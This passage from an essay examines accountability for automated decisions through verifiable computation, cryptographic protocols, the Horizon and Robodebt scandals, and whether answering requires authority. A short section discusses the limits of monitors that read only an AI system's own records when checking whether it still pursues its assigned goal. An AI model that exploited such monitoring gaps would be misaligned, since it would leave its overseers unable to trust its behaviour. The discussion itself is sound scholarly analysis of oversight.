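Such proofs can also show that the rule has certain properties. A lender could prove that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if their gender had been different, without disclosing how it calculates scores.

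A human official cannot offer this much. Herbert can swear that he judged every candidate by the same standard, but he cannot prove it, and he may be mistaken.

### A lottery for visas

Kroll and colleagues' main example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department grants 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. Programming errors led the department to announce incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. Some applicants suspect that the US government chooses its friends as winners. Winners may face reprisals from people who see a visa as a reward for secretly helping the government, so they too have a reason to want proof that the draw was fair.

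Randomness makes cheating easy to hide, because every result could have happened by chance. An official could run the program thousands of times and keep the draw in which a friend won. The department's software also seems to have taken its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw to check it.

The solution is to calculate all the random numbers from one starting number, called a seed. The department would commit to its software and the applications. It would then make the seed by combining numbers from several sources, such as a public draw, independent organisations, and a number it had committed to earlier. The department couldn't control the result, and an auditor with the seed and the applications could reproduce the list of winners. A zero-knowledge proof would let everyone else check the draw without learning who had applied.

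The department could still cheat by entering invented applicants and giving any places they won to its favourites. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to rule out, though research on electronic voting offers some methods. The proof covers only the draw, so somebody would still have to check who was entered in it.

In Bovens's terms, these methods give the forum much better evidence and let ordinary applicants do some of its work, but they don't replace it. Kroll and colleagues say that investigations of fairness should always be open to review after the event, and that a proof of compliance doesn't make a rule lawful or wise. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. If an employer's software learned from years of biased hiring, a proof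 of procedural regularity would show only that the employer applied the same biased rule to everyone. Kroll and colleagues discuss such cases too, so the disagreement is mostly about how much to expect from the tools.

### Blaming the right party

When a check fails, someone has to find out who caused the failure. Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, proposed a definition for cryptographic protocols, which are fixed procedures for exchanging messages in order to hold an auction, say, or sign a contract. Such protocols often depend on notaries or authorities who might cheat. The definition uses a judge, which is a procedure that examines the evidence and names culprits. Roughly, a protocol is accountable for some goal, such as a correct count of votes, if the judge satisfies two conditions:

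- *Completeness*: whenever the goal fails, the judge blames at least one party that broke the protocol.
- *Fairness*: the judge never blames a party that followed the protocol.

Since cryptography is never perfectly secure, the conditions allow for a negligible chance of error. Digital signatures provide much of the evidence. If the auctioneer alone has the auctioneer's signing key, two signed announcements naming different winners prove that the auctioneer cheated.

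Kuesters and colleagues proved that verifiability, which lets people find out whether the goal was met, is a restricted form of accountability. Voters who know that a count is wrong can demand a new one, but without full accountability they may not know whom to remove before the recount. Kuesters and colleagues applied their definition to existing protocols for contract-signing, voting and auctions and found unexpected weaknesses, which made one protocol unusable in practice until the researchers repaired it.

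This kind of accountability can work where prevention can't. In *Accountable Bulletin Boards*, Graf, Küsters and colleagues designed a public list on which an election authority, for example, could post ballots. Everyone should see the same list, but its operators might show different versions to different people. Earlier designs that provably prevented this relied on at least some operators being honest. Graf and colleagues assume nothing about the operators' honesty. If operators cheat, the signed messages identify at least one of them, and any member of the public can run the judge. This protects an election only if the penalties are large enough to deter cheating. The design also can't identify everyone who misbehaves, because some misbehaviour leaves no trace.

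In *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018) tested the protocol from Kroll's doctoral thesis, which is the basis of the tax-office procedure above. Kroll had considered only how to catch a cheating authority. Künnemann and colleagues found that any taxpayer could falsely accuse an honest authority, so the original protocol failed the fairness condition. They added digital signatures and had taxpayers make their own commitments to what they submitted, so that neither side could lie about it later. They also produced a machine-checked proof that the repaired protocol holds both sides accountable.

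Even so, the judge can't always reach a verdict from the records. Suppose the office has kept a faulty log and a taxpayer disputes the result. The result might still be correct, but the judge can't tell from the log, so the judge has to consult what Künnemann and colleagues call an oracle, which knows whether the result was right. In practice the oracle would probably be someone with access to the secret rule, such as a court.

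The judge also needs a theory of what counts as causing a violation. Künnemann and colleagues look for the smallest group whose misconduct would have been enough to cause it. In a hospital, for example, a doctor and the chief of medicine might jointly sign an improper request for a patient's file. If the doctor could also have obtained the file alone by another route, the smallest such group is the doctor, and the chief escapes blame. The obvious objection is that the doctor didn't act alone. Künnemann and colleagues respond by considering only alternatives in which the hospital's monitoring system goes through the same steps as it really did. But they report that experts on causation disagree about which alternatives are relevant, so whoever designs the judge has to pick a theory and should be ready to defend it to the people the judge blames.

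In these models, a doctor also counts as dishonest if a thief signs a request with her key, so the judge will name her. She may have done nothing wrong, but someone would have to ask her to find out. The judge's finding is therefore better treated as a reason to require an explanation from her than as proof that she deserves blame.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Kroll's tools show that software followed a rule. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, has the more ambitious aim of proving that a powerful AI system will not cause certain kinds of harm in the physical world. The proposal builds on the verification procedure that Seshia, a co-author, had described. The model of the environment becomes a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states which of those effects are acceptable. The certificate can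 be probabilistic, showing, for example, that the chance of a serious accident is below one in a million per year if the world model is right.

This approach would help accountability because people could argue about the world model and the specification before the system starts work. A regulator who can't understand a neural network could still read a list of forbidden outcomes and ask why something is missing. If the system did cause harm, investigators could ask whether the world model was inaccurate, the specification left something out, or the verifier had a fault. People would have been in charge of each part and could answer for it. A verified time limit did the same for Matthias's lift, and this approach extends the idea to AI in general.

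The British research agency ARIA backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. AI systems have since become very good at writing proofs, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows, so the verifier looks much more practical in late 2026 than it did in 2024. But that progress doesn't help establish whether a world model is accurate. Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that people can't model the physical world, and human bodies in particular, precisely enough for strong proofs about it. His objection is powerful against a general-purpose assistant that might do almost anything, but weaker against a system that balances a power grid, because engineers already have good models of grids.

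### Mathematics without trusting the author

Pure mathematics needs no world model, so it is where proofs can best replace trust. Once Lean had accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and people had checked the formal statement of the theorem, mathematicians didn't need to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude.

Questioning an author can fail to settle whether a proof is correct. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki released a long proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and few specialists could follow it. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days discussing it with him in Kyoto in 2018. They came away convinced that it had a serious gap, and he remained convinced that they had misunderstood it. Mochizuki had answered for his work by any ordinary standard, but this did not resolve the disagreement, as a proof accepted by Lean would have.

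Machine checking does not settle disputes over credit, however. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The following month a committee of outside experts accepted the proof, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues said in the committee's report that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit. Their complaint is about how OpenAI treated other researchers, and only people can respond to it, by explaining which work they relied on and correcting the record.

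### Dividing responsibility into shares

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) try to prove mathematically that some groups of people and AI agents are too autonomous for any acceptable system of accountability. These groups contain a feedback loop. For example, a diagnostic model might send its findings to a treatment model, which sends recommendations to a physician, who sends updates back to the diagnostic model.

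Tibebu and Shemtaga treat responsibility as a quantity. Every member of the group, human or machine, has a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome, and the shares must satisfy four axioms:

- *Attributability*: a member has a share only if their actions affected the outcome.
- *Foreseeability bound*: nobody's share is larger than the probability that they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they had chosen to do.
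- *Non-vacuity*: at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: the proportion of its actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Λ is the lowest such product in the loop. They argue that the loop has some outcomes that no member can have foreseen with a probability above 1 − Λ, because each member would have had to predict an agent that is partly unpredictable. In the rest of the proof, n is the number of members in the smallest loop that includes both people and AI agents.

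1. Only the members of the loop affected the outcome, so only they can have shares.
2. Each share is at most 1 − Λ, so the total is at most n(1 − Λ).
3. The total must be 1, so n(1 − Λ) must be at least 1, which means that Λ can be at most 1 − 1/n.

This limit is the Accountability Horizon. It is one half for a loop of one person and one AI agent, two thirds for a loop of three, and nine tenths for a loop of ten. If Λ is above the limit, no set of shares satisfies the axioms. The proof doesn't rely on non-vacuity. In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, a trading firm has a smallest loop of three and a Λ of 0.621. The shares can add up to as much as 1.137, which is more than the 1 required. If Λ rises to 0.7, they can add up to only 0.9, leaving at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

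Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that more audits and oversight boards won't help such a firm unless they also make its agents less autonomous. The theorem doesn't apply to groups without a loop, however autonomous the software is. If officials review everything an AI system drafts and the system doesn't react to them in the same round of decisions, somebody can still be accountable.

The axioms assume more than they seem to. Suppose a man loads one of the six chambers of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. If the stranger dies, the man could have foreseen the death with a probability of only one in six. Under the axioms, his share of the responsibility is then at most a sixth, and nobody has the rest, even though no AI was involved. One could reply, as Himmelreich did about drone commanders, that the man should answer for the risk he knowingly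 took, but that reply would apply equally well to people who deploy unpredictable AI agents.

The theorem also assumes that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided up, which Zimmerman and Kiener reject. If two people can each be fully responsible for a harm, the shares needn't add up to 1 and there is no contradiction. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend completeness partly by citing joint and several liability, under which a court can make each of several defendants liable for the whole harm. That seems to count against them, since the shares of two fully liable defendants add up to 2. They also consider weaker axioms. If the shares need only add up to some smaller number γ, the limit moves to 1 − γ/n. They accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

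The claim about foresight is doubtful too. A manager who can't predict a reckless trading program's individual trades may still be almost certain that it will lose money within a year.

Even if the theorem were sound, it would not be about accountability in Bovens's sense. An inquiry can question everyone in the loop without first working out each person's share of the responsibility. And a firm below the limit could satisfy all four axioms by assigning most of the responsibility to its software, which would leave its customers with very little to ask anyone. The paper is more useful as a warning about feedback loops, because people find it harder to foresee what a system will do when it keeps reacting to them.

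### When courts presume that the computer is right

Records can also make accountability worse if people trust them too much. Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office, often showed money missing from branches when none was. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data. The prosecutor was usually the Post Office itself. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010 after she was convicted of stealing £74,000. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal cleared Misra in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of other convictions.

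A change in English law had made such convictions easier. Prosecutors who relied on a computer record once had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this impractical for complex systems, and Parliament abolished the requirement in 1999. Courts then presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. So sub-postmasters needed evidence of faults in a system that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could examine. Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon but didn't get all of it.

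The prosecutions failed the fairness condition in Kuesters and colleagues' definition because they blamed people who had followed the rules. A well-designed protocol would blame a sub-postmaster only on evidence that nobody else could have produced. Horizon's accounts did not meet this standard because Fujitsu's staff could alter them.

Kroll's methods would have helped with some of this. If every branch had signed and published a commitment to its accounts each evening, any later change would have been obvious. But if a bug had recorded the same payment twice during the day, the commitment would have preserved the mistake. Formal verification of the accounting software or an investigator who took the sub-postmasters seriously might have prevented that. Many of them had said for years that they couldn't explain the shortfalls.

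The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, had already suggested that anyone relying on disputed computer records should first have to disclose the system's known bugs and how they manage its security. Kroll and colleagues would also put the burden on whoever keeps the records. They suggest that if an agency can't or won't open one of its envelopes, a court could assume the contents would have hurt the agency's case, as American courts may when someone deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

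## What remains to be answered for when a decision has been proved correct

Formal verification might have found the bugs in Horizon, but it would not have stopped Robodebt, the scheme Australia used between 2015 and 2019 to recover welfare benefits it thought it had overpaid. Robodebt's central calculation did what its designers intended, yet the government had no legal basis for the money it demanded from hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme is therefore a good case for examining how much people must still answer for when a system has been proved correct.

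### Dividing a year's pay by 26

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and during those years the Social Security Act made their benefit for a fortnight depend on what they had earned in it. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, could also see the annual totals that employers reported to the tax office. Before Robodebt, if the two didn't match, a compliance officer would read the file, contact the recipient and ask the employer for details if necessary. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year like this. Under Robodebt, the department planned to deal with 866,857 cases from three financial years, with as little work by staff as possible. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints an overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, describes the steps:

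1. Software compared the earnings each person had declared with the employer's total.
2. If they differed, the department wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
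4. Wherever the average was high enough to reduce the person's benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. The department then demanded the money and added a 10 per cent penalty.

To take simplified figures, suppose Jess earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then has no work for the other 13 and claims benefit, truthfully declaring that she earns nothing. Benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above 150. The program averages her annual income of 26,000 dollars to 1,000 dollars a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit by (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = 425 dollars each fortnight. Over the 13 fortnights of her claim, the program calculates a debt of 5,525 dollars, although she owes nothing.

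Uneven incomes like hers are common among people on benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, notes that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't line up.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, and later cancelled the debts and promised refunds. A class action settlement added 112 million dollars in 2021. The lawyers appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered more evidence, and in June 2026 the court approved another 475 million. According to Services Australia's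 *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 for their money.

### What a proof would have established

Suppose someone had verified the software. Y is a person's income over the year, and r(x) is the amount by which an income of x in one fortnight reduces their benefit. In the example, r(x) is half of the part of x above 150. The specification set the reduction in every fortnight at r(Y/26), and a verifier would have confirmed that the program follows this rule for every possible Y. But the law required r(y), where y is what the person earned in that fortnight. If the specification had used r(y), the verifier would have rejected the program and might have returned Jess as the counterexample.

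The department could also have proved that it applied the same rule to everyone, because the software averaged everyone's income the same way.

Verification would still have been useful. The real software sometimes deleted declared earnings, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. A verifier could have exposed both bugs, but it would not have flagged the averaging.

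Brian Cantwell Smith explains why in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). (This Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, is not the one who wrote about answerability.) A proof of correctness shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. He wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and call this "relative consistency". If the two descriptions disagree, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program. Software that used Jess's payslips would fail a check against the averaging rule, even though it would be right about what she owed.

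In one of his examples, a programmer wants to factor a number C and specifies that the program must return A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, enters 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. Requiring that neither number be 1 would still allow −1 and −14. In 1985 people could verify programs of only a few hundred lines. The proofs of seL4 passed that limit long ago, but this argument doesn't depend on the program's size.

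The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra saw an advantage in separating the question of whether a machine that meets its specification is the one people want from the question of how to design such a machine. *Engineering and Software Engineering* quotes him calling these the "pleasantness problem" and the "correctness problem", with the specification as a "firewall" between them. This separation lets programmers get on with their work, but it becomes dangerous if people assume that solving the correctness problem also solves the pleasantness problem.

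In April 2017 the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported on Robodebt in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). The report examined the business rules behind the software. According to iTnews' *Ombudsman finds DHS 'deficient' in Centrelink data matching*, he was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. Gizmodo Australia quotes a similar passage, which says that the system can calculate a debt accurately if the person can collect their income details and enter them properly. That may well have been true, but it was far from certain that people could do this.

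Glenn also wrongly concluded that the rules matched the legislation, after officials had given his office a false account of the legal advice. According to the Royal Commission, ministers and officials then cited his report to journalists, academics and a Senate committee as proof that Robodebt was lawful. A formal proof might have been even easier to misuse, because fewer people could have said what it left out.

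Even a flawless proof that a decision was correct leaves open who chose the specification and why, whether the data and the model matched the world, and what to do about unforeseen cases and about harm to people when nothing has gone wrong. Someone must also still answer to the people harmed.

### Who chose the average

Cantwell Smith asks whose intention matters if correctness means doing what someone intended. He imagines a country whose people want peace. The president thinks peace requires a strong defence, and the defence department thinks a strong defence requires nuclear weapons. After several more steps, a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four. Even if the technician's program is perfect, the people may not get what they wanted.

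Robodebt went through similar steps. The government wanted savings, and officials in Human Services proposed a cheap way to find overpayments. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that income averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. But the proposal Cabinet approved the following month didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the government would assess income as before.

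A formal specification would have made this harder to hide, because it would have had to include the division by 26, which any minister's adviser could have asked about. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. It also recommended that Cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether they needed new legislation.

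But a specification contains a rule without the reasons for choosing it, and it took years of questioning to find those out. When the Federal Court approved the first settlement in 2021, the judge thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then heard 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 documents. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people. The anti-corruption commission didn't refer either official for prosecution, because criminal courts can't admit key statements from its investigation.

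Better records might have shortened all this by showing sooner what each official had read and written. But someone would still have had to ask the officials what they thought they were doing.

### Two people with the same record

Suppose Tom also earns 26,000 dollars a year, but evenly, at 1,000 dollars a fortnight. For 13 fortnights he claims benefit and declares no income. He does owe 5,525 dollars. His employer's total is the same as Jess's, and so are his declarations to the department. A program that uses only these figures has to treat Tom and Jess alike, so it cannot be right about both.

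This is an instance of a general result from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026). In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, they ask when a monitor can tell from a system's own records whether the system is still pursuing the goal that people set for it. Their Proposition 1 is that if two cases leave exactly the same record but differ in the right verdict, no monitor that reads only that record can be right about both. Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help. For example, a made-up reference in a bibliography can look exactly like a real one, so the reader has to search the literature to check it. They use the term "anchor" for the point where such outside information or human judgment enters a system.

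The proof is short because it relies only on the fact that a function gives the same output for the same input. But it shows what kind of remedy could work. A payslip would have made a difference to Jess, while a second program, an independent auditor repeating the calculation, or a formal proof would not have.

The department gave people a chance to supply the missing information by sending payslips, but in the 2015 trials only about 40 per cent made contact. Many of the others had moved house or stopped checking their online accounts, so silence didn't show whether a person was dishonestly ignoring a letter or had never received it. Some people logged in and confirmed the employer's total because it was right for the year. The department hadn't warned them that it would average this figure and use it against them.

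### A moonrise over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, and the system's model didn't include the moon. According to Cantwell Smith, the officers who assessed the threat doubted the report because of facts that were also missing from the model: the system was new, international tensions weren't especially high, and the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York.

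Smith argued that a proof concerns the relation between a program and a model, and he thought there was no theory of the relation between the model and the world. Simulations don't test that second relation, because they run on the same kinds of models. When he tried to specify a refrigerator, he listed temperature, power, price and volume, but still needed to say that it mustn't weigh more than a ton or fling objects across the room when someone opens the door. People use common sense to fill in many such omissions when they interpret a specification.

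Robodebt's rules didn't provide for some cases. Some people couldn't get payslips because their employer had gone out of business. Others had presumably thrown theirs away, since the department's website had told people to keep them for six months, and the department was now asking about earnings from as long as five years before. A compliance officer could have made allowances, but the software averaged people's earnings when payslips were missing.

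In Jess's case, by contrast, lawyers had warned about averaging before the scheme began, and the Federal Court thought the problem should have been obvious. After a failure, a verifier can at most establish that a case was outside the model. It can't establish whether a careful person would have included the case, which may be the difference between bad luck and negligence. Somebody has to ask the designers what they considered and judge whether it was enough. The designers also have to answer for the general risk, like Himmelreich's drone commander, because they chose how the software would treat people it didn't fit.

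### Debts that were real

About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the class action got no money from the 2021 settlement. The department had worked out their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they supplied, rather than by averaging. The Federal Court of Australia thought their claims would probably fail.

The law may well have been right to treat them differently, but the scheme still hurt some of them. The Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times describes sudden demands for money that people might have spent years earlier. Even people who did owe money couldn't get clear information about how much or why.

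Much of this was bad administration, which the department could have avoided. But even under a better scheme, with every debt lawful and accurate and every letter polite, some people would go without food to repay what they owed. At least on Kiener's account of strict moral answerability, if officials have a duty to guard against such hardship, they have to explain their decision even though they made no mistake.

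Some specifications also permit errors. If a specification allowed one wrong debt in every 10,000 cases, 866,857 cases could produce about 87 wrong debts without violating it. The officials could correct the debts if people complained, but they would also have to explain to those affected why that error rate was acceptable.

### Why Masterton still didn't know

Ms Masterton received a demand for about 4,000 dollars for a period when she was a student on a benefit called Youth Allowance. In 2019 she took the government to the Federal Court. Lawyers had advised the department that averaging couldn't establish her debt, so it used other evidence to recalculate the amount as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. The New Daily (2023) reports that she told the Royal Commission she still didn't know how or why the government had raised the debt.

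The department had made it hard for people to get answers. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation. Staff who set up the system had left the compliance division's phone number out of the first letters to make people respond online.

A machine-checked explanation with every notice would have been a great improvement. Masterton could have seen at once that the department had averaged her income, and she could have objected. But she would have learned only that the software averaged incomes because the specification required it, which is a more detailed version of Herbert's reply to April. She could fairly have asked why the department treated her as earning money when she wasn't, and why it chose to cancel her debt rather than defend its method in court, but only the people who made those choices could have answered.

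The compensation people later received was no substitute for accountability, and the government paid the first settlement without admitting liability. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that when the government agreed to a second settlement in 2025, Cassandra Goldie of the Australian Council of Social Service welcomed the payment but complained that nobody had held the people who designed and authorised the scheme accountable. The anti-corruption findings six months later were a partial answer, about two officials, and came more than ten years after Cabinet approved the scheme.

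### Turning the gaps into further checks

A defender of verification can accept all this and reply that Robodebt only needed more checks. That reply is strong where the problem was the specification, the data or unforeseen cases.

An agency can check its specification against the law, and Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's work on CalFresh suggests how to begin. If the Social Security Act had been translated into logic, a solver could have found that averaging breaks the Act for people with uneven earnings. With better data, an agency can also tell Jess from Tom. Since 2018, large Australian employers have had to report wages each time they pay their staff, and smaller ones have since had to do the same. In 2020 the rules changed so that benefits depend on when people are paid rather than when they earn the money, which fits these reports better.

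Programmers could guard against cases nobody foresees by proving that the software raises a debt only when it has a payslip, bank statement or payroll record for each fortnight in question, and sends every other case to a member of staff. The designers wouldn't need to have thought of closed employers or lost letters. This simple rule would have prevented most of Robodebt's unlawful demands.

Li and colleagues would probably agree. They hold that once better information removes the ambiguity in a record, people can move their judgment from individual cases to the design stage. They sort tasks into five tiers, which can overlap. The first tier covers work a machine can check completely, such as proofs and payment reconciliation. For this work, the need for human checks while the system runs "can approach zero", though people still have to review the specification and the verifier beforehand.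 The fifth covers decisions such as medical sign-off and court judgments, where the governing rules require an answerable person to sign. Robodebt's arithmetic would belong in the first tier even if the decision to demand money belonged in the fifth.

### Where the checks stop

Each new check needs its own standard, however, and that standard can also be questioned. A translation of the Social Security Act into logic, for example, depends on which legal advice it follows. The advice from 2014 stressed that the Act required actual fortnightly earnings. In 2017, while the press was attacking the scheme, a lawyer in the same department advised that the government could use averaged income "as a last resort" if a person supplied nothing better. The software would fail a check based on the first advice and pass one based on the second. A solver could show that the two translations conflict, but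 it could not determine which one states the law correctly.

One could then check the translations against legal rulings. Members of the appeals tribunal had already cancelled some debts because averaging couldn't prove them. But the department followed those rulings only in the individual cases and kept using averaging elsewhere, so the programmers would have needed to know which rulings bound everyone. The question was settled in 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised against averaging and the Federal Court then made a declaration in another recipient's case. Parliament could have changed the law retrospectively to allow averaging. Jess's debt of 5,525 dollars would then have passed every check, and she would have wanted to know why Parliament had done this to her.

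Checking a specification S₀ generally requires a standard S₁, and checking S₁ requires a standard S₂. Unless this goes on forever or turns in a circle, it stops at a standard that somebody accepted without checking it against another.

Li and colleagues compare this to a problem in logic. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for arithmetic and a machine could list its rules. In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens when the statement that the system is consistent is added as a new axiom. The new system is stronger but can't prove its own consistency either, so the step has to be repeated. With the right choices, every true statement of a certain basic kind becomes provable at some stage, but no mechanical test can always recognise those choices.

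The comparison is suggestive but loose. Calculating a benefit takes a few steps of arithmetic, and a verifier can decide every relevant question about them. The regress in Robodebt arises more simply, because a rule doesn't contain the reasons for adopting it. Turing's results also don't show that people can make the choices that machines can't.

The same regress also affects people. A minister who gives a reason for a rule may be asked for a reason for that reason, and will eventually run out, so having a human at the end of the chain doesn't guarantee a better standard. Cantwell Smith makes a similar point when he says that people, like computers, reason with partial models, and that being responsible is different from being correct. But the minister made a choice and can defend it, admit that it was a mistake, and try to change it. The regress therefore supports having someone to answer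 for the standard, though it doesn't show that people would calculate debts better than software.

The extra checks are still useful. Each one moves an argument from thousands of separate cases to a single rule, or from an internal rule to an Act of Parliament that everyone can read. This makes it much easier to hold somebody to account, because they have to answer for one published sentence rather than 433,000 letters.

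Li and colleagues acknowledge that the legitimacy of the final standard lies outside their framework and that society has to judge it. Their fifth tier can't justify the demand for accountability either, because it covers decisions for which the rules already require an answerable person and so takes that demand as given.

### Robodebt without the mistakes

Suppose the Australian government rebuilt the scheme with all these checks: payroll records for every fortnight, a court-approved translation of the law, and a proof for each demand. Jess would never receive a letter. Better verification can keep reducing the harm from bad data, poor models and rules that conflict with the law, although an unforeseen error like the moonrise is always possible.

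Tom would still receive a letter. Suppose he had simply misunderstood the form nine years ago. He accepts the figures but asks why the government is still pursuing him. Australian law set a six-year limit on recovering such debts until Parliament removed it in 2016. A verifier could enforce the law perfectly with or without that limit. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat people who had received benefits differently from other debtors.

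A better proof wouldn't answer Tom's question, because he doesn't doubt that the program followed the rule. He wants the people who chose the rule to justify it to him, and a proof can't do that for them because the choice was theirs. But if the proof and its assumptions hold, nobody can tell Tom that the computer made a mistake, so his question has to go to the people who decided that nine years was not too long.

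## Whether being answerable requires authority over the decision

Suppose Tom takes his question to the department's current minister. She wasn't in Parliament when it abolished the six-year limit, and she has never seen his file. She could still answer him by defending the rule, or by conceding that it is unfair and promising to change it. So people can answer for decisions they didn't make. But if she had no power to change the rule, stop the letters or cancel his debt, Tom might well see little point in talking to her.

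The argument from accountability depends on the premise that answering for a decision requires authority over it. One can defend this premise by appealing to fairness to the person who answers, to the truth of the answer, or to what the person who asks is owed. These defences support different kinds of authority, and none obviously requires a person to decide every case.

### Fairness, truth and the chance to persuade

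It seems unfair to make people answer for what they could not affect. A caseworker might have to review each debt letter before it goes out, using software that records her objections but sends the letters anyway. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing anything, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the system can do next. The caseworker's review is only advisory. Jarmak advises engineers to assign responsibility only where control exists. It would be unfair to blame the caseworker for a letter she objected to, and odd even to ask her to defend it.

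Few people are that powerless, however. Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, which excludes harms they couldn't have foreseen. Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity is enough, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) adopts this reply. The lorry driver had no chance to avoid the child at the moment of the accident, but he had many earlier chances to take precautions. When he checked his brakes, he was already responding to the reasons against running people over. Himmelreich's drone commander had a similar opportunity before sending out the drone.

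An earlier opportunity seems enough to make someone answerable, though perhaps not to justify punishing them.

The argument from truth is that an answer must give the reasons that shaped the decision. Suppose Herbert first reads April's application after she complains, and notices that she lacks a certificate the job requires. The missing certificate might be a good reason to reject her, but it isn't why the company rejected her if neither Herbert nor the software had considered it. Somebody can give a true answer as their own only if their reasons influenced the decision.

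A spokesperson can pass on other people's reasons without any authority, but if April points out that the company hired two people without the certificate, the spokesperson has to go and ask someone. Tom's minister is in a better position. She can't claim Parliament's original reasons for abolishing the limit as her own, but if she reviews the rule and keeps it, she has her own reasons for keeping it and can defend them. This works only if she could have tried to get rid of the rule, because otherwise she hasn't decided to keep it.

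April and Tom may also want to talk to someone who could still change the outcome. Tom might be able to, because Australian law lets officials waive a benefit debt in special circumstances if nobody knowingly gave false information, though financial hardship alone isn't enough. Tom can still complain to an official who lacks this power, but that official couldn't waive the debt even if he convinced them.

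A program can meet part of this demand. If Jess uploads her payslips and the software recalculates her debt as zero, her evidence has changed the outcome without anyone's help. Tom, who accepts the figures, has to persuade someone with the power to make an exception or change the rule.

Officials with this power tend to make exceptions for people who argue well or know whom to call, and Kroll and colleagues designed their methods to prevent such unequal treatment. An agency can limit it by recording its reasons for every exception, so that officials have to answer for those decisions too.

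The person who can reverse a decision also needn't be the one who answers for it. When California's hearings division overturns a refusal of food aid, for example, the agency, not the division, has to explain the refusal. The argument from persuasion therefore supports having someone in the system who can be persuaded, but not necessarily the person who made the decision or must explain it.

### People who answer without deciding

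British ministers have long answered to Parliament for their officials' decisions. In 1954 the agriculture minister, Thomas Dugdale, resigned over Crichel Down, an area of farmland in Dorset that officials had refused to sell back to a former owner's family. In the parliamentary debate on the case, the Home Secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, said that ministers need not defend an official's conduct if they disapproved of it and hadn't known about it. But ministers still had to tell Parliament what had happened, and they kept the power to control and discipline their staff.

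So a minister can answer for a decision without even having known about it, though not without authority over the staff and the rules.

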